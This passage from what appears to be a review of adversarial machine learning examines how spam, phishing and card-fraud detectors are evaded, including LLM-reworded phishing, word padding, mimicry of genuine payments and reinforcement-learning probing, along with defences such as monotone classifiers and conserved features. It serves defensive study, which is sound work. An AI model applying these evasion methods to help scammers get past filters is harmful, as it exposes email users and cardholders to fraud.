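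| Filter | Accuracy, original emails | Accuracy, reworded emails | Extra phishing let through, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 96.83% | 88.00% | about 18 |
| SpamAssassin | 95.83% | 86.50% | about 19 |
| GPT-4o | 98.25% | 93.00% | about 10 |

Half the emails were legitimate, so each point of lost accuracy means the filter missed two more of every hundred phishing emails. Afane and colleagues found that phrases such as "royal family" and "large payment" had made the originals easy to recognise. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, these phrases are useful but non-robust features if the sender may reword the message, because a scammer can ask for the same thing without them. An attacker can guess that such phrases are suspicious without seeing the filter's training data, since most people who use email could name several.

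Rewording would violate the fourth premise if the milder version persuaded fewer people. Afane and colleagues expect the milder version to persuade more people, because a calm, professional message may make readers less wary. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* cites earlier work that found emails written by GPT-4 about as persuasive as those written by human attackers.

GPT-4o lost the least accuracy of the three filters in the table, even though it had also done the rewording. According to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, several studies have found that large language models match or beat smaller transformers trained to detect spam and phishing. Afane and colleagues report that JPMorgan Chase and NTT Security Holdings already use language models to detect phishing. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and both filters and scammers can now use stronger ones.

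A company that uses a general language model to sort its mail, with only instructions, has no labelled collection of its own for an attacker to imitate, so counting words in similar mail may reveal less about the filter. But the company probably rents or downloads the model, so the attacker can get the same one and test messages on it privately. This would be a surrogate attack with an almost perfect surrogate, though the attacker would still have to guess the company's instructions and what else the filter checks.

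### Judging a message by its worst part

Because padding exploits filters that add up the evidence from the whole message, Jorgensen and colleagues combined the evidence differently. Their filter splits each message into parts, estimates for each part the probability that it is spam, and treats the message as legitimate only if every part is. Researchers call this multiple-instance learning. If pⱼ is the probability for part j, then

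P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose the advertisement alone has a spam probability of 0.95 and a block of added words has 0.01. An ordinary filter that adds log-odds would score the advertisement at about +2.9 and the added words at about −4.6, for a total of −1.7, or a spam probability of 16%. The multiple-instance rule gives 1 − 0.05 × 0.99, or about 95%. Adding more innocent text cannot bring this below 95%, provided the filter keeps that text separate from the advertisement.

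The filter has no record of which words the spammer added, so they are hard to separate from the rest of the message. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods. The simplest cuts the message in half. The most successful sorts its words into three groups, with words more common in spam in one, words more common in legitimate mail in another, and the rest in a third. Added good words then fall into the legitimate group and leave the spam group unchanged.

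The researchers used 36,674 emails from a public collection, sorted by date into 11 batches. They trained the filters on each batch and tested them on the next. To simulate a frequency-ratio attack like Lowd and Meek's, they ranked every word in the collection, took the top 1,000, and added up to 500 of these to half of the spam. They set each filter so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam, then measured its recall, the share of all spam that it caught.

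| Filter | Recall, no added words | Recall, 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-instance, words sorted into groups | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Multiple-instance, message cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

The last three rows show standard filters that judge the message as a whole. Naive Bayes had a recall of 0.5, about what it would have had if it had missed every padded message and caught all the other spam. Yet only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 words and other features that the filters used. A rough word list can therefore work even if the filter doesn't use most of the words on it.

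Cutting messages in half fails when the padding is long. If a spammer adds 500 innocent words to the end of a 100-word advertisement, the 300-word first half contains the advertisement and 200 of the added words. When Jorgensen and colleagues spread the added words through the message, recall fell further, to 0.506. The position of the added words does not affect the method that sorts words into groups.

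Jorgensen and colleagues also tested that method against an attacker who had the exact training set and the list of features the filter used, and who added every good word on that list to every spam message. The method's recall fell to 0.743, and only 77% of the messages it blocked were spam. Logistic regression's recall fell to 0.057. They considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. This attack also used more of the useful words and padded twice as many messages as the earlier one, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the better knowledge alone.

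A filter that ignored all words except those typical of spam was immune to padding, but it caught at most 75.7% of spam. A filter therefore loses useful evidence when it ignores words typical of legitimate mail, which also matters for designs that use only non-negative weights. The multiple-instance rule makes false alarms more likely too, because any part of a legitimate message can trigger one. If a legitimate email has three parts and each looks 10% likely to be spam, the rule gives the whole email a 27% probability of being spam.

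The defence also requires some part of the message to look like spam. Jorgensen and colleagues did not test disguised words, and a well-reworded scam like those Afane and colleagues produced may contain no suspicious part. Splitting a message counters added text, but attackers have less need to add text now that language models make rewriting easy.

### What a frozen filter leaves out

Mail providers report far better results than these experiments found. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* reports Google's claim that Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and a similar claim by Yahoo, but doesn't explain how either company measured its rate. The figures probably include a lot of crude spam, so they are weak evidence of how often a careful attacker succeeds. When rates are this high, even a small drop matters. Of 50 million messages, a filter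 that blocks 99.9% lets through 50,000, and one that blocks 99.8% lets through 100,000.

Afane and colleagues' Gmail test is closer to practice than an experiment on a downloaded filter, but it differs from a real campaign. They sent the emails to test accounts themselves, so Gmail could not use the original scammers' sending records and probably never received enough copies to detect a mass mailing. Their results show that wording affects Gmail's decision when much of the other evidence is missing.

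Retraining is the other large omission. After Jorgensen and colleagues added just ten good words to half of the spam in the training data, nearly every filter resisted padding much better. With 30 words, padding began to make spam easier to catch, except for the filter that sorts words into groups. Its recall fell slightly, but it remained the best. The researchers warn that retraining works only if later spam uses the same good words, as it did in their experiment because both sets of words came from one list.

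A spammer can switch to new words, but other mail changes too. In one archive of spam from 2002, Fawcett found words that surged for a week or two and then nearly vanished, such as those from a scam about a Nigerian bank account. An attacker who counts words in old spam will therefore misjudge some of what the filter currently looks for. Old legitimate mail may mislead the attacker less, since Lowd and Meek found useful good words in 17-year-old newswire.

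Fawcett also combined the 2002 spam archive with the legitimate mail he had saved himself that year. He estimated that spam would have made up 67% to 99% of the mail of somebody who received both, depending on the week. Laboratory tests usually fix this share, often near a half, and accuracy measured at one share doesn't carry over to another. Fawcett also quotes the technology chief of BrightMail, a filtering company, who argued that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose, because users then have to search their spam folders. Jorgensen and colleagues' filters, by contrast, could be wrong about one in ten of the messages they blocked. A stricter operator would have to raise the threshold for blocking, which would make the spammer's task easier than it was in the experiment.

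A success rate measured against a fixed filter best describes the first messages of a campaign, before anyone has reported them and before the sender has a bad record. Mass spam soon becomes easier to catch, because it must be sent in volume to be profitable, and that volume gives the provider examples for retraining. A scammer who writes to one company's accountant sends very little mail and may need only one message to get through.

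## Fraud detectors

Unlike a spammer, someone who pays with stolen cards can make only a limited number of attempts, because the bank may block each card at the first suspicious payment. The thief also has worse data, because banks keep their fraud records private, while anyone with an email account receives spam. In fraud detection, the hardest premises to satisfy are therefore the second, that an attacker can find proxy features from similar data, and the fourth, that the attacker can change those features without giving up too much.

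*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi et al., 2026) puts worldwide losses from card fraud in 2024 at $33.41 billion. Yet few studies have examined attacks on card fraud detectors (Lunghi, Molinghen et al., 2025, *FRAUD-RLA*).

### What a card thief knows and controls

A payment reaches the bank as a few raw fields, such as the amount, the time and the merchant's country. The bank then computes more features from the history of the card and of the terminal that took the payment. Lunghi and colleagues call these aggregated features. For example, the bank might divide the amount by the customer's average payment. A thief chooses the amount without knowing this ratio. If the thief spends $60 to look modest, the ratio is 1.5 for a customer whose average payment is $40, and 5 for one whose average is $12.

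Lunghi and colleagues write a transaction as

x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

where x_c holds the features the attacker controls, such as the amount, x_k holds those the attacker knows but cannot change, such as the details of the card, and x_u holds those the attacker does not know, such as the card's past payments. A thief could discover the past payments by infecting the customer's phone or computer with malware, but that is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, so few thieves could do it on a large scale. Earlier research that they cite found that most fraudsters seem to ignore the cardholder's previous behaviour when they first use a stolen card. Lunghi and colleagues assume that the thief understands in general how detectors build their features but doesn't know the trained weights, which banks keep updating.

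In some ways the thief has more freedom than someone attacking an image classifier. Investigators look only at the few payments that seem most suspicious, so a payment that gets past the automatic checks doesn't have to look normal to a person. The thief also doesn't have to start from a particular payment and change it as little as possible. But the thief can't test an attack beforehand, because every attempt is a real payment and a refused one can get the card blocked.

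Lunghi and colleagues object that surrogate attacks require labelled examples, which outsiders can rarely get. Fraud is also rare: in the public dataset that most studies use, 492 of 284,807 payments (0.17%) are fraudulent. Someone sampling at random from such a source would need nearly 58,000 correctly labelled payments to collect 100 frauds. The objection is weaker for experienced gangs, who know which of their own past payments were fraudulent and which ones the bank refused.

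### A transfer rate of 94%

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the best-known transfer result for card fraud in *Foe for Fraud*. They used the public dataset of payments made by European cardholders over two days in 2013. To protect customers, its publishers kept only the time and the amount in their original form and replaced the other features with 28 principal components, each a weighted sum of the original features.

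Fok and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which scores a payment by adding up weighted features, and it caught 92% of the frauds in the test data (its recall). With full access to the model, they then moved every feature of the caught frauds one gradient step towards "legitimate", and recall fell to 56%. They also tested the altered frauds on a random forest, which had caught 95% of the unaltered ones. The forest missed 34 of the 36 altered frauds that the logistic regression had missed, a transfer rate of 94%.

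*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, repeats this figure as evidence that a bank gains little protection from combining different kinds of model. The experiment is not strong enough to support that conclusion.

The 94% covers only the frauds that had already fooled the first model. The attack altered about 90 frauds in all, so its 34 successes are a little under 40% of them. A thief with a surrogate could hold back payments that the surrogate flagged, so 94% might still be the right rate for the payments actually made. But that assumes the surrogate resembles the bank's model as closely as it did here, where both models had learned from the same records. Fok and colleagues suggest the shared records as a reason for the high rate. In practice, the thief would need the bank's own table of labelled payments.

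The altered features are a more serious problem, because the buyer sets the amount and time of a purchase but nobody sets its principal components. In the one altered fraud that Fok and colleagues show in full, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, the time moved by about two seconds, and each of the 28 principal components moved by 2.2.

Suppose a bank has only two original features, the amount a in hundreds of dollars and the number of payments b the card has made that day. Let the components be 0.6a + 0.8b and 0.8a − 0.6b. An attack that lowers the first component by 2.2 and raises the second by 2.2 raises a by 0.44 and lowers b by 3.08. The thief can easily spend another $44. But if the card has made one payment that day, the altered record shows about minus two payments, which is impossible. With 28 components and unpublished weights, nobody outside the original project can work out what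 payment an altered record describes, or whether such a payment could exist.

Fok and colleagues also didn't compare their changes with random changes of the same size, so we can't tell how much the gradient contributed. A shift of 2.2 is large for some components, one of which went from almost zero to −2.2. On the same dataset, Zeng and colleagues allowed much smaller changes, and a strong attack with full access to a neural network changed none of its decisions. Their test sample contained only about ten frauds, so this is weak evidence of safety. They treat the dataset as having no meaningful real-world constraints and use it only as a control, although one of them, Huaming Chen, also worked on *Foe for Fraud*.

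Fok and colleagues' data preparation may also have helped the attack. They added synthetic frauds to balance the classes, and they describe this step before the split into training and test data. If they worked in that order, the models could have trained on synthetic frauds built from frauds in the test data.

### Copying genuine customers

Mimicry is in effect a data-only attack that uses statistics of genuine payments alone, so the attacker needs no labelled frauds. The attacker collects genuine payments, estimates how their features are distributed, and makes fraudulent payments with values drawn from that distribution. The attacker hardly needs labels even for genuine payments, because fraud is so rare that a random sample of 1,000 payments from the 2013 dataset would contain about two frauds.

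Lunghi and colleagues describe two earlier studies, by Carminati and colleagues in 2018 and 2020, of attacks on BankSealer, an online banking fraud analysis system. These studies are closer to banking practice than work on anonymised components, because the attacker creates raw transactions and the detector computes aggregated features from them. One method imitated genuine users. Another trained a substitute model on transactions resembling the bank's, which could be old or come from a different institution if the patterns were similar enough. Both methods assumed that malware on the customer's device had revealed the customer's past payments.

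Lunghi and colleagues tested what happens when the thief doesn't have that history. They simulated customers and terminals, which kept the meaning of every feature, and trained a random forest and a neural network to detect fraud. They paired each model with a rule that rejected extreme values. The table shows how often the best version of mimicry got a payment through.

| Features the thief can set | Random forest | Neural network |
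|---|---|---|
| All of them | 86% | 90% |
| All except those based on the terminal's history | 57% | 60% |
| All except those based on the customer's history | 66% | 75% |
| Only those of the payment itself | 26% | 33% |

The last row is the realistic case for a thief who has only a card number. The forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds in this data and the network missed 19%, so careful imitation gained the thief relatively little. It isn't clear that imitation helped at all, because the best method in that row drew values at random from a range and did slightly better than three methods that modelled genuine payments in more detail. When the thief could set every feature, the two methods that modelled how features vary together got 83% to 86% of payments past the forest, compared with 68% or 69% for the random draws. The third method, which modelled each feature separately, did no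 better against the forest than the random draws. Knowledge of the distribution therefore helped only when the thief could set the features to match it.

Models of genuine behaviour built from 1,000 payments did about as well as models built from the entire training set. In this simulation, the second premise held because the thief easily found the proxies, but the fourth failed because most of the proxies were out of the thief's reach.

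Lunghi and colleagues' own attack, FRAUD-RLA, starts with no data. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program proposes values for the payment features it can control, observes whether the detector accepts the payment, and adjusts its next proposals. Against the neural network, this worked far better than mimicry. When the program controlled only the payment's own features, its average success rate was about 80% over the first 300 attempts and 97% over 4,000. Against the random forest in the same setting, the averages over the same numbers of attempts were 24% and 28%, about the same as for mimicry.

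These results fit poorly with the study's premise that thieves have few cards. When the program could set every feature, it succeeded against the forest in an average of 15% of its first 300 attempts. If the bank blocks a card whenever it refuses a payment, those attempts would use up about 255 cards. The simulated detector also always answered immediately, and the researchers trained it on data that was half fraud. They say the attack is no immediate threat to any real system, and mention limits on how often payments can be made and delayed feedback among the things they did not model.

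### Payments and loans that could exist

Researchers who work on tabular data distinguish three kinds of constraint. Some features must not change, such as a date of birth. Others must keep a valid form, so a card can't be half Visa and half Mastercard. Features may also depend on one another, as a total depends on its parts. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies and counted how many took each practical question into account.

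| Question considered | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Any of the three kinds of constraint | 44 |
| All three kinds | 13 |
| Whether the attack transfers to another model | 15 |
| Whether the altered record looks plausible | 11 |
| Whether the altered record keeps its true label | 6 |

All 53 studies measured how often the attack fooled a model, but only one, on credit scoring, also measured how much money the bank lost. The review also describes FIGA, an attack by Gressel and colleagues that seems to be a data-only attack. It picks the features that are most informative about the label and changes them according to the difference between the class averages, making it a tabular version of the difference-of-means attack on images.

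Making attacks respect a table's logical constraints added little computing time in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), so researchers have little excuse for ignoring them. But satisfying these constraints is only part of what makes an attack realisable. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks don't fully capture borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks.

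Zeng and colleagues measured how much the constraints matter. They attacked a neural network with full access to its parameters and counted the altered records that changed its decision and obeyed the dataset's rules, averaging the counts over three runs. They tried three methods. The simplest ran an ordinary attack and discarded invalid records afterwards. A better method repaired the record after every step. In the loan data, for example, a $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month implies a monthly instalment of about $332, so if the attack changed the instalment, the program restored that amount. The strictest method also let the attack change only the fields that a real attacker could influence.

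| How the attack treated the rules | Online payments | Loans | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid records discarded afterwards | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Records repaired at every step | 93.7 | 2,071.0 | 17.0 |
| Repaired, and only attacker-controlled fields changed | 4.3 | 2,832.3 | 13.0 |

All three detectors look safe in the first row only because that attack ignores the rules and so rarely produces a valid record. An attacker who follows the rules from the start does much better, so a bank that tests its detector by discarding invalid attacks will underestimate the danger.

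The results in the last row depend on who supplies the useful information. In online payments, most of the features that predict fraud belong to the institutions involved, and restricting the attacker to other fields removed nearly all the successes. Loan applicants, by contrast, report their own income and choose the amount, purpose and length of the loan, so the restriction did not weaken the attack. The attack with repairs alone changed about 2,830 decisions, 73% of them valid, and the restricted attack changed about the same number, all valid.

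Some of the successful attacks on loan classifiers may not be evasion from the lender's point of view. An applicant who exaggerates their income is no more likely to repay, but one who asks for a smaller loan may be, and then the lower risk score is correct. According to the review, Kireev and colleagues argue that this distinction is unimportant because any attack that achieves the attacker's aim is a threat. That is reasonable for stolen cards, since a fraudulent payment remains fraudulent, but less convincing for loans, because the lender loses nothing if the applicant really has become a better risk.

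Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether attacks transfer between models, so their figures apply to an attacker who already has the detector. They limited each change by its statistical size rather than its cost, and they acknowledge that a measure based on money would be better.

### Ready-made models for tables

A bank can now classify payments without training its own model, by using a published tabular foundation model that was trained on large numbers of artificial tables. The user gives the model a table of labelled examples, called the context, along with new rows, and the model predicts the new rows' labels. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on loan applications, phishing web addresses and intensive care records. They did not test card fraud, though their loan data comes from the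 same source as Zeng and colleagues'.

The table shows transfer attacks between TabPFNv2 and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is often used to detect fraud. Each figure is the share of positive records, such as phishing addresses, that the target still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Data | XGBoost, no attack | XGBoost, attack computed on TabPFNv2 | TabPFNv2, no attack | TabPFNv2, attack computed on XGBoost |
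|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 67.9% | 32.7% | 59.6% | 28.8% |
| Phishing addresses | 97.4% | 53.1% | 97.0% | 62.5% |
| Intensive care | 80.4% | 57.3% | 70.5% | 50.4% |

Attacks that obeyed the datasets' rules thus transferred in both directions between two very different kinds of model. The results varied a great deal with the surrogate, however. On the loans, attacks computed on a neural network called VIME damaged TabPFNv2 and TabICL about as much as attacks computed on those models. But STG, a network that selects which features to use, scored 66.0% without an attack, and no attack from another model brought it below 59.8%. The third premise, that the target relies on the same signals, can therefore hold for one model and largely fail for another trained on the same table.

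Djilani and colleagues then varied what the attacker knew about the data. The surrogate was always the same foundation model as the target. Its context was a tenth of the target's context, a separate sample from the same training data, or the same context as the target's.

| Data and target | No attack | A tenth of the context | A separate sample | The exact context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 59.6% | 46.0% | 32.6% | 9.2% |
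| Loans, TabICL | 59.6% | 43.4% | 27.9% | 10.1% |
| Phishing addresses, TabPFNv2 | 97.0% | 62.2% | not tested | 25.4% |
| Phishing addresses, TabICL | 96.7% | 53.5% | not tested | 20.3% |
| Intensive care, TabPFNv2 | 70.5% | 36.9% | 35.4% | 30.8% |
| Intensive care, TabICL | 75.5% | 50.4% | 40.3% | 30.5% |

An attacker with a separate sample did 54% to 64% as much damage as one with the exact context on the loans, and 78% to 88% as much on the intensive-care records. The paper's figures show that the exact context was more effective on the loans than more examples from the same distribution, although its text states the opposite. Results varied widely between runs, by about ten points in some cells.

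Because the model is public, an attacker who obtains the exact context table can build a surrogate identical to the target, which makes the attack white-box.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested the same type of model on records of network traffic. In most settings, changes computed using queries worked better than random changes of the same size. The researchers allowed every feature to change and didn't enforce the rules of network traffic, so they describe the result as a weakness of the model and don't claim that an intruder could produce such traffic.

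### What a bank can infer

Keeping genuine payments secret probably gives a bank little protection. In Lunghi and colleagues' simulation, 1,000 of them were as useful to an imitator as the whole training set, and many shops handle more than that in a week. Records of which payments were fraudulent deserve more care, because a good surrogate needs them and an outsider can't easily collect them. A bank that uses a tabular foundation model should guard its context as strictly as the weights of a model it had trained itself. It should also assume that other banks' old records might help an attacker, as the substitute-model attack on BankSealer suggests.

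Features based on a customer's own history protect the bank because a thief may know exactly how they work and still be unable to set their values. They are less useful when a thief has taken over the customer's online account and can read the statements. They also provide little information about a new customer, and a patient thief can change them by making small, ordinary payments first. Features based on the terminal cover some of these gaps, and in the simulation the two types together were far more effective than either alone. A lender has fewer such features, so it has more reason to check what applicants declare, or to use monotone constraints, which stop the risk score from moving in the wrong direction when a field changes.

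Limits on attempts increase whatever protection the features give. Suppose a bank blocks a card at its first refused payment, and each payment gets through with probability p, independently of the others. The thief then makes an average of p/(1 − p) successful payments per card. At 26%, the success rate of mimicry against the forest that uses only the payment's own features, that is about one successful payment for every three cards. At 86%, it is about six per card. Real payments aren't independent, since each one alters the card's history, but the calculation shows why a moderate fall in the success rate can make the fraud unprofitable.

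Blocking individual cards doesn't stop a gang from learning from the detector's decisions. If it has thousands of stolen card numbers, it can make one payment with each and pool the results, much as FRAUD-RLA learned from a new card at every step. To limit this, a bank has to count refusals across cards, for instance by merchant, device or delivery address, though the gang will try to vary those too.

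## Choosing and constraining features as a defence

The four premises also show where a defender can intervene. The data will always contain proxy features, because honest people will keep writing about meetings whatever a filter does. But a defender can choose which signals the classifier relies on, make those signals harder to change, or keep attackers from learning what they are. Attackers learn about defences, so a fair test of a defence assumes the attacker knows how it works.

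Retraining on successful attacks can't stop all of them, as *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) explains using malicious files in Flash, a format once common for web animations. Some attacks produce an input unlike anything in the training data, where the classifier's answer is almost arbitrary, and retraining should correct it. Others produce an input with the same feature values as a legitimate one, so no learning algorithm can tell the two apart. For example, if a spam filter records only whether each of 500 words appears, and a spammer can match the record of a real email, the filter has to block both messages or neither until its designers choose features that distinguish them.

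### Selecting features by the cost of evasion

Engineers often discard features before training, to save computing time and avoid learning noise. The usual methods keep the features that predict the label best, which can make evasion easier. Suppose ten suspicious words nearly always occur together. A filter gives each a weight of 1 and blocks any message that scores 5 or more, so a spammer whose advertisement contains all ten has to disguise six of them. Because the words are redundant, an engineer keeps only two, each with a weight of 5. The new filter treats ordinary mail almost exactly as the old one did, but the spammer has to disguise only two words.

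Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, propose choosing features by accuracy and cost of evasion together. Out of d available features, their method looks for the m features that maximise

G(θ) + λ S(θ), subject to θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_d = m

Here θₖ is 1 if the classifier keeps feature k and 0 if it doesn't. G is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs. S measures how hard the classifier is to evade. For word features, it is the smallest number of words an attacker has to change to get a message through, averaged over all the spam. λ sets how much accuracy the engineer will give up for security. The method divides λ by the largest S among the candidates to keep the two terms comparable.

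For example, adding one candidate word to the filter might give an accuracy of 97.5% and force spammers to make four changes, while adding a second word instead might give 97.0% and force five. An ordinary method picks the first word because it gives higher accuracy. With λ at 0.5, the scores are 0.975 + 0.5 × 4/5 = 1.375 and 0.970 + 0.5 × 5/5 = 1.470, so the new method picks the second.

Zhang and colleagues know of no way to estimate S without attacking the classifier, so their program trains and attacks a new classifier for every candidate set of words. To choose 100 words out of 500 by adding one at a time, it has to examine about 45,000 sets. They consider this acceptable because engineers select features before deploying the filter.

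They tested the method on the TREC 2007 email collection, with a linear classifier and 2,500 training messages. They set λ as high as they could without losing more than one percentage point of detection on unaltered spam. One attacker knew the classifier completely, and another had only 500 emails to train a surrogate. Without an attack, the new method and ordinary selection detected about the same amount of spam. Under attack, the new method did significantly better against both attackers, whether it selected 100, 200, 300 or 400 words.

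The method made evasion harder but not impossible. Zhang and colleagues concede that even an attacker with 500 emails could still get a spam message through almost every time by changing up to 20 words, provided the attacker knew which words the filter used. The method should be more valuable where each change reduces the attacker's gain, as when a thief has to lower the amount of a payment.

A simpler idea is to spread a classifier's weights evenly, so that no single word matters much. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between how even their weights were and how hard they were to evade. The ten-word and two-word filters show how this can happen. Both have perfectly even weights, but one is three times as hard to evade, because the difficulty also depends on which words spam contains, and evenness doesn't measure that.

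Zhang and colleagues' other experiment concerned malicious PDF files. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can't easily remove any without corrupting the file, so they allowed only additions. The method then mostly kept features with higher values in malicious files than in legitimate ones, because an attacker who can only add objects can't lower those values. They suggest that engineers could prefer these features and skip the simulated attacks.

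### Scores that added content cannot lower

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, turn that preference into a rule, by making every weight in the classifier zero or positive. The proof that this stops padding is short. Let xᵢ be 1 if a message contains word i and 0 otherwise, and let the filter block any message whose score s(x) reaches the threshold. A sender who only adds words changes some of the xᵢ from 0 to 1 and none from 1 to 0. If x′ is the padded message, then

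s(x′) − s(x) = w₁(x′₁ − x₁) + … + wₙ(x′ₙ − xₙ) ≥ 0

because no weight and no bracket is negative. A blocked message therefore stays blocked whatever the sender adds, even if the sender knows every weight. In the bare-bones spam filter, "meeting" would have a weight of 0 instead of −1, and the advertisement would keep its score of 3.5. The word still predicts legitimate mail, and an attacker can still discover this from similar data. What fails is the third premise, that the target relies on it.

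The same argument applies to a neural network with only non-negative weights, as long as each unit's output never falls when its input rises. Both kinds of classifier are monotone, meaning that increasing a feature never lowers the score.

Fleshman and colleagues trained ordinary and non-negative versions of two spam filters and two malware detectors. One detector looked for six-byte sequences in a program, and the other, a neural network called MalConv, read all the program's bytes. The attackers knew the models' weights and could only add words to an email or an unused section to a program.

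| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 2006 collection | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100%, with 7 added words | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 collection | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100%, with 4 added words | 0% |
| Malware, byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100%, with 41 added sequences | 0% |
| Malware, MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |

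The accuracy columns give results on unaltered inputs. Fleshman and colleagues accept the loss partly because the non-negative detectors' extra errors are mostly missed malware, which security companies prefer to false alarms. The non-negative spam filters, however, both missed more spam and blocked more legitimate mail. On the 2006 collection, the filter caught 82.0% of spam, and 91.2% of the messages it blocked were spam. If the test mail contained as much spam as the whole collection, about two thirds, the filter blocked roughly 15% of legitimate messages, compared with about 7% for 2007. Few mail providers could accept either rate. Nothing else in a real letter about a prize can offset its suspicious words, because the filter counts no feature as evidence that a message is legitimate.

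A non-negative filter discards most of its features, so discarding features does not always help attackers. Dropping redundant signs of spam helps spammers who disguise words, but dropping signs of legitimate mail hurts spammers who add those signs to their messages.

Monotone malware detectors have lost accuracy in other studies too. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that the monotone classifier of Incer and colleagues detected 13% less malware when the test accounted for time. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), from the security company Kaspersky Lab, found that a monotone detector that reads a log of what a running program does also lost some accuracy. But the detector never cleared a program it had already flagged, because new lines in the log could only make the program look more malicious.

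Recent work tries to reduce this loss of accuracy. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, write that current attacks never evade monotone detectors but that these detectors often perform much worse on unaltered files, because they can't count harmless features as evidence that a file is safe. Their detector turns each feature of a program into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position, a step called max-pooling. An added feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so only the last part of the network has to be monotone, and the part that interprets the features can use any weights. Adding up the lists, as detectors commonly do, would let a harmless feature cancel a malicious one. The multiple-instance spam filter of Jorgensen and colleagues also classified a message by its most spam-like part, but it relied on a guess about how to divide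 the message.

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) proposes letting easily changed features lower the score, but only by a limited total amount. Suppose a filter treats a spam probability of 95% or more as a confident detection, which is a log-odds score of at least 2.9. If the easily changed features together can never lower a score by more than 2.9, padding can't turn a confident detection into a legitimate verdict. These features can still decide doubtful cases, where they improve accuracy most, so a spammer can still get a mildly suspicious message through by padding it.

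### Removing, replacing and diluting

The proof covers only additions. A spammer who replaces "prize" and "winner" with words that have no weight lowers the advertisement's score from 3.5 to 0. Fleshman and colleagues leave rewritten spam out of their tests and argue that the defence is still worthwhile because it forces spammers to use an attack that takes more work. That argument was stronger in 2018, before language models made rewording easy.

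Malware authors often use packing, which scrambles a program to hide its real content until it runs. A detector that reads the file without running it can't detect the suspicious parts, and constraining the signs of its weights doesn't solve this. The usual solution is to run the program in a controlled environment and monitor its behaviour, as the Kaspersky Lab detector does.

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* defines guarantees that cover some removals. A PDF file has a tree structure, and one guarantee is that no deletion within any two main branches of a malicious file can make the classifier accept it. Another covers unlimited insertions, but only into malicious files, whereas Incer and colleagues required monotone behaviour for legitimate files as well.

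Adding content to a file can also lower the values of some of its features. This is how 0.6% of malicious files evaded the non-negative MalConv. MalConv reads inputs of a fixed length, about 2.1 million bytes, and fills up shorter files with a special padding symbol. Malicious files in the training data were probably shorter than legitimate ones on average, so the network learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. An added section replaced some of the padding and so made the file look less malicious to the network. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest preventing the network from learning anything from the padding symbol.

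Features that measure proportions have the same weakness. *Against All Odds* (2020), which describes the winning defence in a malware evasion competition, warns that normalising features lets an attacker shrink the values of malicious features by adding other features. If "prize" makes up 2 of a message's 40 words, its share is 5%. Adding 360 other words cuts the share to 0.5%, which lowers the spam score if the filter gives that share a positive weight. A feature that records only whether "prize" occurs would keep the same value.

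*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) sets out two ways to make a detector that an attacker provably can't evade. The first uses only features that are hard to modify, with any classifier. The second uses only features that the attacker can increase but not decrease, with a monotone classifier. The paper also proves that every robust classifier can be interpreted as a monotone one after suitable processing of its features, so its framework, ERDALT, learns that processing together with a monotone classifier. Such proofs cover only a specified list of changes the attacker can make, so they don't protect against an attacker who finds a change missing from the list.

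### Features an attack cannot do without

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) studies conserved features, which an attacker can't change without losing the attack's malicious function. Its experiments used detectors of malicious PDF files and EvadeML, a tool that alters such files while keeping them malicious. Retraining a detector on the files EvadeML produced defended it against EvadeML in every case.

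Generating working files is slow, so researchers often alter feature values directly and retrain on those, without checking that any file could have them. This did not adequately protect detectors that judge a PDF by its structure. It became effective when researchers kept the conserved features, which malware depends on, fixed during retraining, probably because the altered examples had been removing these features and so training the detector to give less weight to its best evidence.

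The hardened detectors also withstood other attacks that produced working files, including some that defeated the conserved features. This is encouraging because nobody can be sure they have identified every conserved feature correctly.

Keeping the conserved features fixed amounts to choosing a more realistic set of changes the attacker may make, which Ilyas and colleagues call Δ.

A conserved feature helps a classifier only if it also predicts the label. Every spam message has to give the reader some way to respond, but so do most honest messages. A scam has to ask for money, but the scammer can word the request in many ways, so a filter would have to understand the message to recognise it. Card fraud has a better candidate, because the thief has to move money or goods to a place the thief can reach. Features built from the customer's and the terminal's history are closer to the other approach,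 which is to use features that are hard to modify.

### What adversarial training selects

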